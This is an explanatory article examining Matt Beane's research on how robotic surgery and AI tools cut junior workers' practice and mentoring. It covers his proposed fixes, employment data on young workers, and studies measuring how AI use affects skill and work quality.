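# Matt Beane's proposals for preserving human skill alongside AI systems

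## Why does Beane think AI stops people learning their jobs?

Matt Beane teaches technology management at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and studies how people learn their jobs in workplaces that use robots and artificial intelligence (AI). An alumni profile, MIT Sloan's *The War Between Technological Productivity and Human Skill*, traces this interest to his childhood, when he followed his father, a general contractor, around job sites. Beane later earned a doctorate at MIT, wrote a book, *The Skill Code* (2024), and co-founded SkillBench, a company that measures how AI tools affect people's skills. He argues that people become good at a job mostly by helping someone who is already good at it. Robots and AI let the expert work without that help. Employers take the faster output, and junior workers lose the practice, even though nobody decided to stop teaching them.

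### Where skill comes from

In an interview for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, Beane defined skill as the ability to produce results reliably under pressure. By this narrow definition, a trainee surgeon who can recite the steps of an operation isn't skilled unless she can also carry on when a vein starts to bleed. Beane told McKinsey that modern jobs, with their many specialized roles, demand more formal training than older ones did, but he treats that training as a starting point. On the podcast episode *Matt Beane on the 3 Cs of skill development* (2025), he said the main source of skill is "attempting to solve complicated problems with an expert nearby".

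His book cites two surveys in support. In 2011 the consultancy Accenture found that only one worker in five felt they had learned any new job skill through formal training in the previous five years. Paul Osterman of MIT later surveyed a representative sample of working Americans and found that only half had received any training. The surveys establish that formal training reaches few people and teaches them little, but not that experts taught everyone else, since people also learn alone or from peers. Beane relies on older research on apprenticeship and his own fieldwork for that claim.

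From the fieldwork he drew three conditions for healthy skill development, which he calls the three Cs:

- Challenge means working close to the limit of one's ability, though not at it. The learner is focused and uncomfortable, like a surgeon sweating at the controls through a dissection she can only just manage.
- Complexity means understanding the system around the task. The example in the MIT Sloan profile is a factory line worker who looks up from her own station and watches how colleagues package and ship the part. When the line breaks down she is likely to have ideas for fixing it, and her next job may be line lead.
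- Connection means a bond of trust and respect between people. In a talk that IT Revolution's *Expert Discussion with Dr. Matt Beane* (2024) summarizes, Beane imagined a junior software developer who works hard because he wants a senior's respect. The senior will hand over real work only once the junior has earned it.

Beane arrived at the three by looking for what people who had succeeded had in common. That is a reasonable way to find candidates, but it is weak evidence that any one of them is necessary, as he says connection is.

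### Two hands or four

Beane's main evidence comes from operating rooms. His paper *Shadow Learning*, which *Administrative Science Quarterly* published online in January 2018 and in print in March 2019, combines two studies. In the first, an ethnography (long, close observation of people at work), he spent two years comparing robotic surgery with traditional "open" surgery at five hospitals. The second is a set of blinded interviews at 13 more top-tier teaching hospitals, with senior surgeons and with trainees whom those surgeons considered either high-performing or average.

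Beane's accounts of how much surgery he watched differ. The most exact figures, 94 operations lasting 478 hours, come from an article he wrote for *IEEE Spectrum*, reposted as SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). Robohub's *Beyond safety* (2015), an essay from before the paper came out, gives close to a thousand hours and ten hospitals for interviews. In *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*, Beane (2018) wrote of "hundreds" of procedures. The paper's abstract confirms the two years, the five sites and the 13 further hospitals, but gives no count of hours or operations. The lower figures are safer to cite.

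The robot is the da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical. Beane shows what it changed by following a resident (a qualified doctor training as a surgeon), whom he calls Kristen, through two prostate operations.

In the open operation, Kristen helps make an eight-inch incision, and the senior surgeon, known as the attending, joins her. Both have their hands inside the patient for most of the next few hours. Open surgery takes "four hands and two people most of the time", as Beane put it in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), because one person holds tissue back while the other cuts. The attending cannot finish without Kristen, so she practises even if he doesn't feel like teaching. She may get to try some of the delicate dissection around the nerves, and at the end she closes the wound while a more junior resident watches.

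Six months later, the patient lies under a thousand-pound robot with four arms that reach in through keyhole incisions. The attending steers the arms himself from a console about 15 feet away, and they replace the extra hands a resident used to provide. The resident either stands at the bedside suctioning smoke and fluid or sits at a second console and watches.

Letting Kristen take the controls has therefore become a choice, and the immediate reasons are all against it. She is slower and makes more mistakes than the attending, who is responsible for the patient. In the Robohub essay, Beane describes an expert removing possibly cancerous lymph nodes in ten minutes and a resident struggling for forty minutes to do the same. Most attendings want their residents to learn, but the patient comes first, and Kristen is lucky to operate for 15 minutes out of four hours.

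The practice residents did get was also worse. In open surgery, a resident who falters still has work to do with her hands, but at the console the attending takes over completely by tapping a screen. One resident said this felt "like a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap". Beane calls this style of instruction "helicopter teaching", in which the attending corrects the resident often and very publicly, and repeatedly takes away and returns the controls.

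Beane estimated that residents across his sites got ten to twenty times less practice on the robot than in open surgery. Kristen's case fits this estimate only if all the time her hands were in the patient counts as practice, including time spent holding tissue. By that count, she got four hours in open surgery and 15 minutes on the robot, a factor of sixteen. The paper's abstract doesn't include the estimate, which is best read as a rough ratio from field observation.

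Other researchers' work supports the direction of the finding more firmly than the size of the effect. Surgical educators noted in *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* (2018) that the robot makes surgeons less dependent on assistants. A recent study of robotic lung operations, *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators*, used data from the console and found that senior trainees did 15 to 23 percent of the operation, depending on the measure, and junior trainees did very little. The senior trainees' share is low, but still two to four times Kristen's.

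The evidence is mixed on whether a second console gives trainees more practice. Intuitive introduced it so that a surgeon could pass control to a trainee, much as a driving instructor does, but Beane saw no notable rise in residents' operating time at hospitals that had one. The review *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents* includes a study by Leon and colleagues in which trainees in gynecological surgery performed significantly more steps with two consoles than with one (an odds ratio of 3.37). So the same equipment can give trainees more practice in one department than in another. Training has also changed since Beane began his observations in 2012. According to Stanford Department of Surgery's *General Surgery Premieres New Robotic Surgery Curriculum* (2025), residents there must complete online modules, simulator work and bedside assistance before they sit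 at a live console, and the stated aim is for faculty to entrust them with more of each operation.

Ethnography is good at showing how something happens, and Beane could watch the controls change hands and ask both people why. His comparison with open surgery also rules out the explanation that robotic training suffered because American residents' working weeks had shrunk from 120 hours to 80, since the shorter weeks reduced their practice in both kinds of surgery. But a study of five hospitals can't establish how common the problem is across the profession. The robotic operations Beane watched all used the da Vinci system, and most were in urology, the specialty with the longest experience of it. He chose urology to find best practice, so less experienced departments may have done worse. They may also have done better, for a reason that some of the residents he studied had discovered.

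### Learning in the shadows

A minority of residents became good at robotic surgery anyway. Beane guesses it was about one in five at leading institutions, according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*. He calls what they did shadow learning, because it bent the norms of medical training and happened out of sight. The paper describes three shadow learning practices.

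Some residents specialized prematurely, turning to robotics in medical school or even earlier at the expense of general training. They sought out research projects and mentors that would bring them near a robot. If a surgeon nicks a vein during a robotic operation, the team may have to undock the robot fast, cut the patient open and repair the damage by hand. Beane's data suggested that early specialists would not be ready to do this.

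Others turned to abstract rehearsal, spending their spare time on simulators and recorded operations. One resident told Beane he had watched one hour-long video perhaps 200 times. The simulator software often ran only on the real console, so residents had to stay into the evening and wait for an empty operating room. Neither method fully prepared them for errors, because surgeons tend to publish recordings in which nothing goes wrong, and senior surgeons complained that the simulators contained too few of the ways errors compound.

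*Undersupervised struggle.* The third group found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision, often against hospital policy. Some worked under star surgeons who ran several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part of each. Others rotated from elite hospitals into places with less robotic experience, where the attendings assumed they were experts and were in less of a hurry. These residents told Beane they were often tense and nervous, but he thinks they learned from the struggle.

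None of this would work as a training program. A hospital can't make it policy to leave beginners alone with patients, and looking expert in a less experienced department works only if few people do it. Console time is also scarce, and attendings gave more of it to residents who already operated well, which left less for their classmates. Beane concedes in the article on SurgRob that ordinary apprenticeship has a limit too. It needs one expert and one learner together on real work, so it can't grow quickly when a whole profession has to retrain at once.

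In *AI is No Match for This Ancient Skill-Building Strategy*, Beane compares Kristen with Beth, a resident at the same hospital who had attended a similar medical school and had the same formal robotic training and the same attending. Beth watched a great deal of surgery on YouTube and operated with little or no supervision, and the attending let her operate between ten and fifty times as long as Kristen. Because the two had the same formal training, it is hard to attribute Beth's success to it. But Beth may have been more gifted or more driven to begin with, and that may have led to both her shadow practices and her extra console time, so the comparison doesn't establish that the shadow practices caused her success.

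Beane's general account says that skill comes from working on hard problems with an expert nearby, yet in these cases his best learners often made their progress with the expert out of the room or on a screen. One can reconcile the two by noting that rehearsal made residents good enough to earn an attending's trust, which got them time at the controls. Still, the surgical evidence supports challenge more strongly than the other two Cs.

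Trainees who did not find a way around the problem still graduated with full legal authority to perform robotic surgery. One senior surgeon told Beane that "these guys can't do it". Beane said at IT Revolution that the hospitals that hired them later took senior surgeons off their normal work for six to nine months of remedial teaching, under names such as "proctoring".

### From the operating room to the office

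Beane calls the general pattern the novice-optional problem. A technology lets an expert do more of the work alone, so a junior's help, and the learning that came with it, is no longer necessary. He began looking for the problem outside surgery, largely through other researchers' fieldwork. In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, Beane (2020) reports what Callen Anthony of New York University saw at an investment bank. Junior analysts there had come to pull raw reports from software and pass them to senior partners, who valued the companies themselves. One group ignored the new arrangement and kept analysing together. It was slower and made errors that were hard to catch, but its juniors learned the whole process, and the group discovered that the bank's software packages sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

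The chip design example in Beane's book is closer to today's AI. Senior engineers used to have juniors run the simpler analyses behind a chip's layout, and gave them feedback while they worked. A newer tool searches through possible layouts overnight, which could take a superb engineer five or six days. The senior engineer now judges the tool's output, and the junior has almost no part in the process.

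By 2024, Beane counted 31 settings besides surgery in which he had tested the idea. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because much of the material comes from other people's studies, designed for other purposes, and a researcher would have little to write about in settings where juniors kept learning as before. He does report one clear exception, bomb disposal, where a robot brought novices and experts closer together, which suggests that the technology alone does not determine whether juniors learn.

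Beane makes the same argument about language models. A senior developer used to give the routine parts of a project to a junior and explain things along the way. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, now does those parts. Beane told Korte (2026), in *The cost of moving fast*, that a senior developer now gets through two weeks' work in a couple of hours, and so has no reason to turn to a junior colleague. He infers this from surgery and from what he hears from the companies he talks to and sells to. He also told Korte that there is "not nearly enough research" on whether cutting junior staff harms a firm's productivity in the long run.

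In the same interview he cited a report by the AI company Anthropic as finding that people there no longer go to each other, which is stronger than what the report found. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Its AI model, Claude, had become the first place they took questions that once went to colleagues, and some said they had fewer chances to mentor or collaborate as a result. One said junior people came with questions less often. These are self-reports from one unusual firm, collected in August 2025, and better models have since replaced the ones employees were using. But an engineering head at the company later told Fortune (2026) that work on the Claude Code team, which builds its coding agent, had begun to feel lonely because everyone was busy with their agents. The team started pair-programming lunches, which she judged a success.

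Anthropic's employees described a slightly different problem from Kristen's. In the operating room the expert stopped needing the novice, but at Anthropic the novices had also stopped asking the expert. A junior developer, unlike a surgical resident, can use the machine too. At the IT Revolution event, the host, Gene Kim, described a trial of coding assistants with about 50 people, in which the juniors wrote and committed far more code than before, but senior reviewers found that it was not fit for production. Those juniors had the hands-on practice that Kristen lacked. If Beane's mechanism holds for them, it must work mainly through the loss of what the McKinsey interview calls connection, because they can produce a lot of code without an expert ever seeing how they wrote it or having much reason to look before the end.

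## What should organizations change so that juniors still learn?

Beane bases his advice on bomb disposal, his exception to the novice-optional problem. *How can we preserve human ability in the age of machines?*, an extract from *The Skill Code*, uses an expert, Ernie, and his trainee, Deshaun, to show how a robot changed the work. Before the robot, an expert like Ernie put on a 75-pound protective suit and walked up to the device alone, while the trainee waited in a bombproof truck a hundred meters away. Ernie kept his radio reports short because nobody knew how long he had. They could discuss the job afterwards, but the trainee had been too far away to watch.

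The PackBot, a 40-pound robot that looks like a small tank with one arm, entered military service in 2002. Ernie and Deshaun now sit side by side in the truck. Deshaun steers the robot with a controller much like a PlayStation's, while Ernie watches the surroundings, thinks about tactics and asks questions that make Deshaun do the same.

Beane gives more credit to the decision to hand Deshaun the controller than to the robot's design. Ernie could just as easily have kept it and left Deshaun to watch, like Kristen at her second console. Beane writes in the book that someone "decided that the trainee would take primary physical control", but in his talk for IT Revolution the same year he said the arrangement came about by accident. Perhaps somebody made the choice for convenience and the training benefit followed. If so, the case is good evidence that the arrangement helps people learn, but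 not that organizations will choose it for that reason. Ernie also benefits because he can think about the wider scene once his hands are free, whereas an attending surgeon who gives up the console mostly gets a slower operation.

### A method, or advice to find one

*The Skill Code* proposes a general procedure, "discover, develop, deploy". As Beane explained it to McKinsey, leaders should discover where challenge, complexity and connection are healthy in their organization, where they aren't, and why. They should then develop a way of working that suits the organization, which may mean changing the technology itself, and deploy it. He offers no standard solution because he thinks every profession and firm will need its own.

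At IT Revolution, Beane advised leaders trying out a coding assistant to form a small group of people of different ranks and roles, and have them decide what good productivity and skill growth would look like. Juniors in the group must be free to say that they no longer get to do the work. The group should also look for shadow learners, to understand what they are doing but not to copy it. Beane would pay cash for good data and offer "failure bounties" to people who admit to a stupid use of the tool.

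Steven Hunt, a psychologist who has made his career in human-resources technology, reviewed Beane's book for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. He recommended it but found no scalable solutions in it. Beane asks, for example, how a firm could measure and reward recovery from minor mistakes, and Hunt replies that psychologists have studied this extensively and have tested methods for it. Hunt wanted a chapter on tools such as aptitude assessments, coaching software and virtual reality for practising dangerous skills. Simulated practice had already disappointed senior surgeons in Beane's study, but Hunt is right that the book lacks scalable solutions, and its "Discover, develop, deploy" is so general that it would apply equally well to introducing a new payroll system.

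Beane has since become more specific, telling IT Revolution that firms should decide where to use AI for much smaller pieces of work, rather than switching it on or off for a whole function, as they mostly do now. A programming job might break down into 97 subtasks, of which 11 are worth having a senior and a junior do together while AI does the rest. The junior might slow the team down on only three of those 11, so the firm would know exactly which work was slower because of training. The numbers are illustrative, and choosing the right subtasks for joint work is difficult.

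Beane found another technique already in use when he and five doctoral students interviewed people at more than 80 organizations about AI in software development. As he described it on *Matt Beane on the 3 Cs of skill development*, a senior engineer gives each of four or five juniors an impossible task, perhaps three weeks' work in eight hours or less, so that they have to rely on AI as much as they can. Everyone expects the code to have subtle flaws. The senior then sits down with each junior, points to the three or four areas with problems, and leaves the junior to work out what the problems are and fix them. Juniors' flawed code caused the trial that Gene Kim described to fail, but here the juniors learn by fixing it.

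Beane estimated that 80 percent of the code was usable and that the group was ten times as productive as before. He had not published the study when he gave these figures, which are based on what firms told the interviewers. Several firms seem to have come up with the practice independently, which is more persuasive than the figures.

Beane would also like AI agents to introduce employees to projects that would stretch their skills. An employee's agent would read her email, calendar and documents, check with the agents of project managers across the company, and suggest a suitable project. He had not seen anyone build this. He also thinks executives should use their buying power by giving competing AI vendors two extra weeks to show that their product will leave employees more skilled as well as more productive.

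These proposals partly answer Hunt, because they are techniques a firm could try, but it is unclear whether they scale. In July 2026 Beane told Korte that even the best leaders he meets do all of this by hand, and that he had yet to find a firm trying to automate the learning process. He hopes that measurement, which his company SkillBench sells, will change that.

### The teaching hospital's bargain

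Managers also need an incentive to use such techniques. Beane told Korte that managers should lose part of their bonus if they don't create work that supports both the expert and the junior and still gets done, even if it sometimes takes longer. His model is the teaching hospital, which could hire another surgeon for not much more money but instead puts a resident in the operating room and accepts a slightly slower operation in order to train her.

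Beane's own research shows how fragile this bargain is. Kristen worked in a teaching hospital and still got very little time at the controls. Good intentions weren't enough, which is a fair argument for adding financial incentives. But the easiest measure to base a bonus on is the time experts and juniors spend together, and a recent study of mentoring suggests that rewarding that time would be a mistake.

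Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source software under the guidance of volunteer mentors. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than three years of the mentors' private mailing list and on interviews with 15 mentors and administrators in June and July 2026. Mentors had always judged what newcomers understood by looking at their work, but AI had made the work an unreliable sign of understanding. One mentor accepted an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the person couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another received 5,000-line submissions from people who expected a full review within two days. When that mentor asked contributors why they had made a change, they replied with AI-generated answers.

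AI saved mentors time on onboarding, summaries and first-pass review, but they spent more of their time checking code and enforcing rules, and less teaching. Several described fatigue or a drain on their time, and one organization left the program because it could no longer handle the load. These mentors had volunteered to teach, so they had no wish to cut novices out, but AI still got in the way of learning. A manager whose bonus depended on hours of contact could therefore hit the target with hours spent on checking and enforcement rather than teaching.

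The study offers firms a better rule, which is that newcomers must understand what they submit. Mentors could check this by asking newcomers why they had done it that way and how they had tested it, and newcomers learned from the conversation. It probably has to happen live, given the replies another mentor received. Some organizations instead restricted AI-written code, so mentors had to work out who or what had written it, which one called "next to impossible". Others asked newcomers to disclose their use of AI, and a mentor who then ran extra tests estimated that reviews took 20 to 30 percent longer.

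Xing and colleagues also propose a framework, AIM, in which an organization picks one of five stances on AI, from prohibition to advocacy, and then limits the number of newcomers and open submissions to what its mentors can handle. They interviewed no newcomers, so their evidence about learning is limited to what mentors noticed. Volunteers can also leave more easily than employees can. Still, the concern about capacity applies to Beane's impossible tasks, because a senior who sets five of them has to read five large batches of AI-written code.

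### Juniors who teach seniors

Seniors would need less pushing if juniors had something to offer them, such as knowledge of a new technology. A senior professional is usually too busy to take a course in the technology, and clients expect her to be an expert already. She can learn on the job from a junior who knows it, and give the junior access to harder problems in return. Beane calls this an inverted apprenticeship. The book includes it for experts whose skills go out of date, a group Hunt complained the book neglected.

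The research behind the idea is less encouraging than the idea suggests. In *Inverted Apprenticeship*, Beane and Anthony (2024) compared their fieldwork in urological surgery and investment banking and found four ways seniors set up these arrangements: seeking, stalling, leveraging and confronting. The seniors kept or improved their position in all four, though how much they learned about the technology varied widely. At least three of the four undermined the learning of the most junior people involved.

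Beane said on the podcast that many arrangements in which juniors teach their seniors AI are exploitative and make the junior "pay double", but that some benefit both sides. A firm that leaves the terms to the seniors should expect an exploitative arrangement. It would do better to settle beforehand which of the senior's problems the junior will get to work on.

Juniors may also be limited in what they can teach senior colleagues about AI. MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* describes interviews with 78 junior consultants in July and August 2023, just after they had used the AI model GPT-4 on a business problem. The researchers, among them Kate Kellogg of MIT, asked the juniors how they would deal with managers' likely concerns. The juniors suggested training users to check the results for errors, whereas AI experts would prefer a model that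 links to its sources. The juniors mostly proposed changing people's habits on a single project and rarely considered the system's design.

The study was early, and junior staff have had three more years of practice since then. It also didn't test whether seniors learned anything from juniors. But it fits Beane's account of what juniors and seniors each contribute. A junior may know how to get a result from the tool but still need a senior to recognize when that result is dangerous.

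### Are firms still hiring juniors?

These proposals assume that a firm has juniors. Beane told Korte that in uncertain times companies hold on to senior staff, who make fewer mistakes and need less managing, and that companies that do this will lose. He also told Korte that leaders should cut staff only as a last resort. On the podcast, however, he said that having fewer juniors would be right in many cases.

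The best-known evidence comes from US payroll records held by ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in other occupations. This left the exposed group 19 percent behind the others, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Firms seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

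One of their newer findings bears directly on Beane's argument. Young people lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. If the pattern holds, firms want more tacit knowledge while offering beginners fewer of the jobs where they could acquire it.

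It is much less clear that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers have blamed AI too soon, because the jobs most exposed to AI are also the ones people can do from home. They used records of 243 million hires and 407 million job postings. According to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, the effect of AI largely disappears once they separate it from remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for remote work, but the gap they found remained.

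If remote work were the reason juniors learn less, that would complicate Beane's argument but not refute it. He told Korte that virtual companies, including his own, have to work hard to replace what people used to pick up by walking down the hall. Juniors lose contact with experts whether the cause is remote work or AI, though a firm could fix some of the damage from remote work by changing where people work.

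Evidence from other countries is milder. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette of Statistics Canada, found that, up to December 2025, employment generally grew whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. The French Treasury saw an apparent slowdown in young people's employment in 2026, but judged that research could not yet determine AI's total effect. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms early that year, Genre and Parpais found that firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, but this forecast covers all workers, not juniors in particular.

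Some large employers are still recruiting beginners. Fortune (2026) reported that Salesforce was hiring 1,000 graduates and interns, and that Amazon planned to take 11,000 software engineering interns, about as many as in earlier years. Many junior jobs begin with an internship, though an internship is not itself a junior job.

### A bet on 1.4

In making the case to Korte for training juniors, Beane described a bet in which a firm's productivity immediately rises to 1.4 times its present level, but then stalls or slowly falls. Most leaders would refuse, he said, yet many are in effect accepting. He now sees skill development as the change in productivity over time, so a firm that stops developing skill gives up future growth for one immediate gain.

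He gave no rates for what happens after the jump, so the table below assumes some for illustration. Firm A takes the bet, starts at 1.4 and loses 2 percent a year. Firm B keeps training, starts at 1.0 and gains 5 percent a year. In year *n*, A produces 1.4 × 0.98^(*n*−1) and B produces 1.05^(*n*−1).

| Year | A, that year | B, that year | A, total so far | B, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
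| 3 | 1.34 | 1.10 | 4.12 | 3.15 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 1.22 | 6.73 | 5.53 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 7.99 | 6.80 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.55 | 12.80 | 12.58 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 1.63 | 13.95 | 14.21 |

B's annual output overtakes A's in year 6, but its total output doesn't catch up until year 11. At the end of year 5, B's total is still behind by 1.2, more than it produced in year 1. A manager who changes jobs every four years would never see B ahead and would look worse for having chosen it. If A only stalls at 1.4, which Beane's bet also allows, B's annual output overtakes A's in year 8 and its total catches up in year 15.

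Staff turnover lengthens the wait. Suppose so many of B's trained people leave that it gains only 1 percent a year. B then overtakes in year 13 and catches up in total in year 24, while the firms that hired those people benefit from the skills B paid for. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* argues that AI makes this old problem worse. Professional firms used to accept losing people they had trained because juniors did valuable work while they learned. If AI does that work, nothing covers the cost of training them.

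In *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*, the veteran programmer Kent Beck is more hopeful. He estimates that AI cuts the time before a junior developer breaks even from 24 months to 9, which leaves less time for her to quit before the firm recovers its investment. He says this works only if her managers care more about what she learns than what she produces. With a payback period that short, B's early losses would be much smaller than in the table. The Summer of Code mentors would ask whether his estimate includes the senior developer's time.

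A larger uncertainty is whether B's skills will still be worth having in year 11. AI has improved so quickly that a firm might reasonably expect it to do much of the firm's expert work by then, and in that case A made the better choice. Each new generation of models makes it harder to defend Beane's assumption that people will keep supplying taste, problem selection and architecture. He told Korte that AI can execute these but not originate them.

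Beane sees a role for government when one firm pays for training and another benefits, because neither has enough reason to provide it. In a passage that SIOP quotes, he compares the loss of skill to pollution, because firms get a quick boost but "don't feel the pain of robbing the next generation of its skill". Robotic surgery fits the comparison well, since the cost of remedial teaching fell on the hospitals that later hired the residents. The comparison fits less well where a firm promotes from within, since that firm will eventually run short of experts itself and so, unlike a polluter, has a reason to act.

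Beane has called for a new "infrastructure for apprenticeship", according to UC Santa Barbara. A government could subsidize firms that train, or tax those that don't, much as it might tax pollution. To do either, it would need to measure how much skill a firm was building or losing, and few firms can measure this themselves.

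## How can anyone tell whether an AI tool builds skill or erodes it?

Beane thinks firms have adopted AI without any way to see what it does to their people's skills. "Everybody bought a gas pedal," he told Korte, "but nobody has a speedometer or a steering wheel." In his interviews at more than 80 organizations, everyone from developers to technology chiefs asked for a clearer measure of the return on AI spending, and some chiefs described boards almost yelling at them for a number. But return on spending depends on output, which the Summer of Code mentors found to be a poor guide to what a newcomer understands.

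In *How Engineers Actually Use GenAI*, a talk to technology executives in Las Vegas, Beane (2025) proposed looking at how people work with AI as well as what they produce. He wants firms to collect turn-by-turn telemetry, a time-ordered record of each exchange between a worker and an AI system, and to link that record to the resulting work.

### A record of every exchange

SkillBench, which Beane founded with Juho Kim of the Korean university KAIST, collects this record through SkillMeter, an extension for a developer's code editor. SkillMeter saves the developer's chat with the AI model and each change to the code, but not individual keystrokes. Software on the developer's own machine then compares the chat with the code changes to work out whether each part of the finished code came first from the human or the AI, and which exchanges led to it. It links these results to the pull request,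 the set of changes a developer submits for colleagues to review, because the firm can judge quality there.

A record like this might show that developers who question the AI write better code, but that wouldn't prove the questioning helped, since better developers may ask more questions. SkillMeter therefore also sends developers nudges as part of an experiment. Suppose it prompts a random half of them to write a fuller opening request, and their code is better than the other half's. If the groups are large enough, the random selection rules out the explanation that the nudged developers were better to begin with.

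The Commonwealth Bank of Australia agreed to host such an experiment, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. When Beane spoke in 2025, he had two weeks of data from nine developers whom the bank considered among its leading AI users. The AI had produced about 25.1 million characters and the developers 3.4 million, a ratio of roughly seven to one, which Beane rounded up to ten. The developers accepted around 40 percent of what the AI offered.

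Even in this group, some developers didn't use AI at all. Some let it lead and made only minor changes, while others used it to try out ideas and then reworked the code heavily before submitting it. Some replies to the AI came so fast that Beane suspects the developers were pasting in code without reading it. One developer wrote far longer opening requests than the rest. Beane suggested tracking the length of these requests because he thinks the start of a conversation matters much more than the eleventh turn.

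He called the data from the nine developers only suggestive and expected about a hundred times as much for the final analysis. More data will make the numbers more reliable, but it won't establish what they mean for learning. A developer may reject most of the AI's code because of good judgment or because the model is bad, and a long pause may be time spent thinking or time away from the desk.

Chat logs and code changes also contain little information about connection, which Beane considers essential. They show how a junior developer worked with the AI, but not whether she then discussed the result with a senior colleague, unless that discussion left comments on the pull request.

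Beane wants to turn telemetry into "fitness rings for AI", modeled on the smartwatch rings that fill up as the wearer moves. They would show people whether they are building better judgment and habits, as well as how much they produce. He also wants the rings to be social, so that colleagues can learn from one another. A smartwatch can measure movement directly, but judgment has no agreed unit, so Beane would need to establish which habits in an AI conversation lead to skill before the rings could reward them. His research on finance professionals suggests one possible habit.

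### The study under embargo

In the Las Vegas talk, Beane described a study that he couldn't discuss fully because it was under embargo and review. Professionals had spent eight to ten hours on a complicated task with AI. Using AI content improved their work, he said, but something else about how they interacted with the system was "twice as bad" as the content was good.

*Evaluations at Work* (Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from that May, had already described what is almost certainly the same study. Beane and Kim are co-authors. A March 2026 revision, *Precision Proactivity*, identifies the harmful factor as extraneous load, which is mental effort caused by how information is presented, not by the difficulty of the task.

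The researchers hired 34 finance professionals through the freelancing site Upwork and gave each of them up to ten hours to value a fictional tire manufacturer that was considering a merger. The participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Because the researchers had invented the company's accounts, the figures couldn't have been in the model's training data. The researchers divided the job into 116 subtasks, and experienced finance supervisors graded the work on each one. Software estimated how much of ChatGPT's material ended up in each part of the final report, including material the participant had paraphrased.

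The researchers estimated extraneous load from the transcripts rather than by asking participants how strained they felt. They calculated how far ChatGPT's replies strayed from the subtasks the person was working on. If a user asks how to project a company's cash flows and ChatGPT explains how to choose comparable companies, the reply is still about financial valuation, but the user has to work out what to do with an answer to a different problem. The researchers separately measured intrinsic load, which is the difficulty of the subtask itself.

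Across 1,178 person-subtask pairs, people who used more AI content got better grades, and people whose conversations carried more extraneous load got worse ones. Task switching, in which the model brought up a subtask the user hadn't asked about, was the most damaging. Long or wide-ranging answers did no separate harm once the analysis accounted for switching. When users introduced complexity themselves, by asking about several related subtasks together, their work tended to be better.

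Extraneous load was associated with lower quality mostly among less experienced people. Among the 20 with below-median experience, a rise of one standard deviation in extraneous load was associated with a grade about 0.61 points lower. Among the 13 more experienced professionals, the drop was 0.22 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Experience did not change the relationship between intrinsic load and quality. Beginners don't yet know the order of the stages, so experts may find it easier to recognize and ignore a suggestion that belongs to a later one.

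The paper supports the direction of what Beane said on stage better than the details. Extraneous load had a coefficient about 1.4 times as large as the one for AI content, not twice as large, although the ratio was roughly two to one among the less experienced. Beane also said that the systems contributed more to the problem than people did and were harder to nudge away from it. The difference in contribution disappears once the analysis includes controls. Models and users both tended to carry on as they had begun. A confusing request made the model's next reply slightly more confusing, but a confusing reply had no detectable effect on how the user wrote the next request, so if anything users were harder to nudge than models.

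He also spoke of AI content boosting quality, but the study can't establish that, because nobody randomly assigned people to use more of it or to receive more confusing replies. A hard subtask might confuse the user, lead the model off track and lower the grade. The researchers tried to allow for this by including intrinsic load, but they acknowledge that their measure of it is imperfect. GPT-4o is also several generations old. Lepine and colleagues expect the problem to persist or get worse in stronger models, but those models can stay on track for longer, so the experiment needs repeating.

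### Tools that ask first

Lepine and colleagues advise toolmakers to keep the AI on the user's current subtask unless the user invites it to go further. The system could keep a running list of what the user is working on and check each draft reply against it. Anything outside the list would appear as an optional topic at the end or in a section the user can open. Current models tend to answer everything at once, but when a request is confused, the system should slow down and deal with one or two issues. It should also adjust to the user, since guidance that helps a novice can hinder an expert.

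They also suggest that the AI should confirm the scope of a task before starting on it. An experiment at Microsoft Research comes close to testing this. For *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 American workers write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid work. For the first brief, a random half used an interface that required them to specify the message, the reader and the outcome they wanted, and then choose how to break the job down, before it drafted anything. For the second brief, everyone had an ordinary chat window.

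The questions raised scores on the first brief by 0.09 points on a four-point scale, and the same people scored 0.07 points higher than the others on the second brief, which they wrote without the questions. Both gains are small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. An AI model did the main scoring. Human raters, who read a sample of 107 briefs, found gaps of about 0.44 points on both tasks, but they saw the headings and formatting that the researchers had removed for the AI judge. On the second task, the people who had answered the questions also gave the AI clearer instructions, scoring 14.4 out of 39 against 11.1 for the others.

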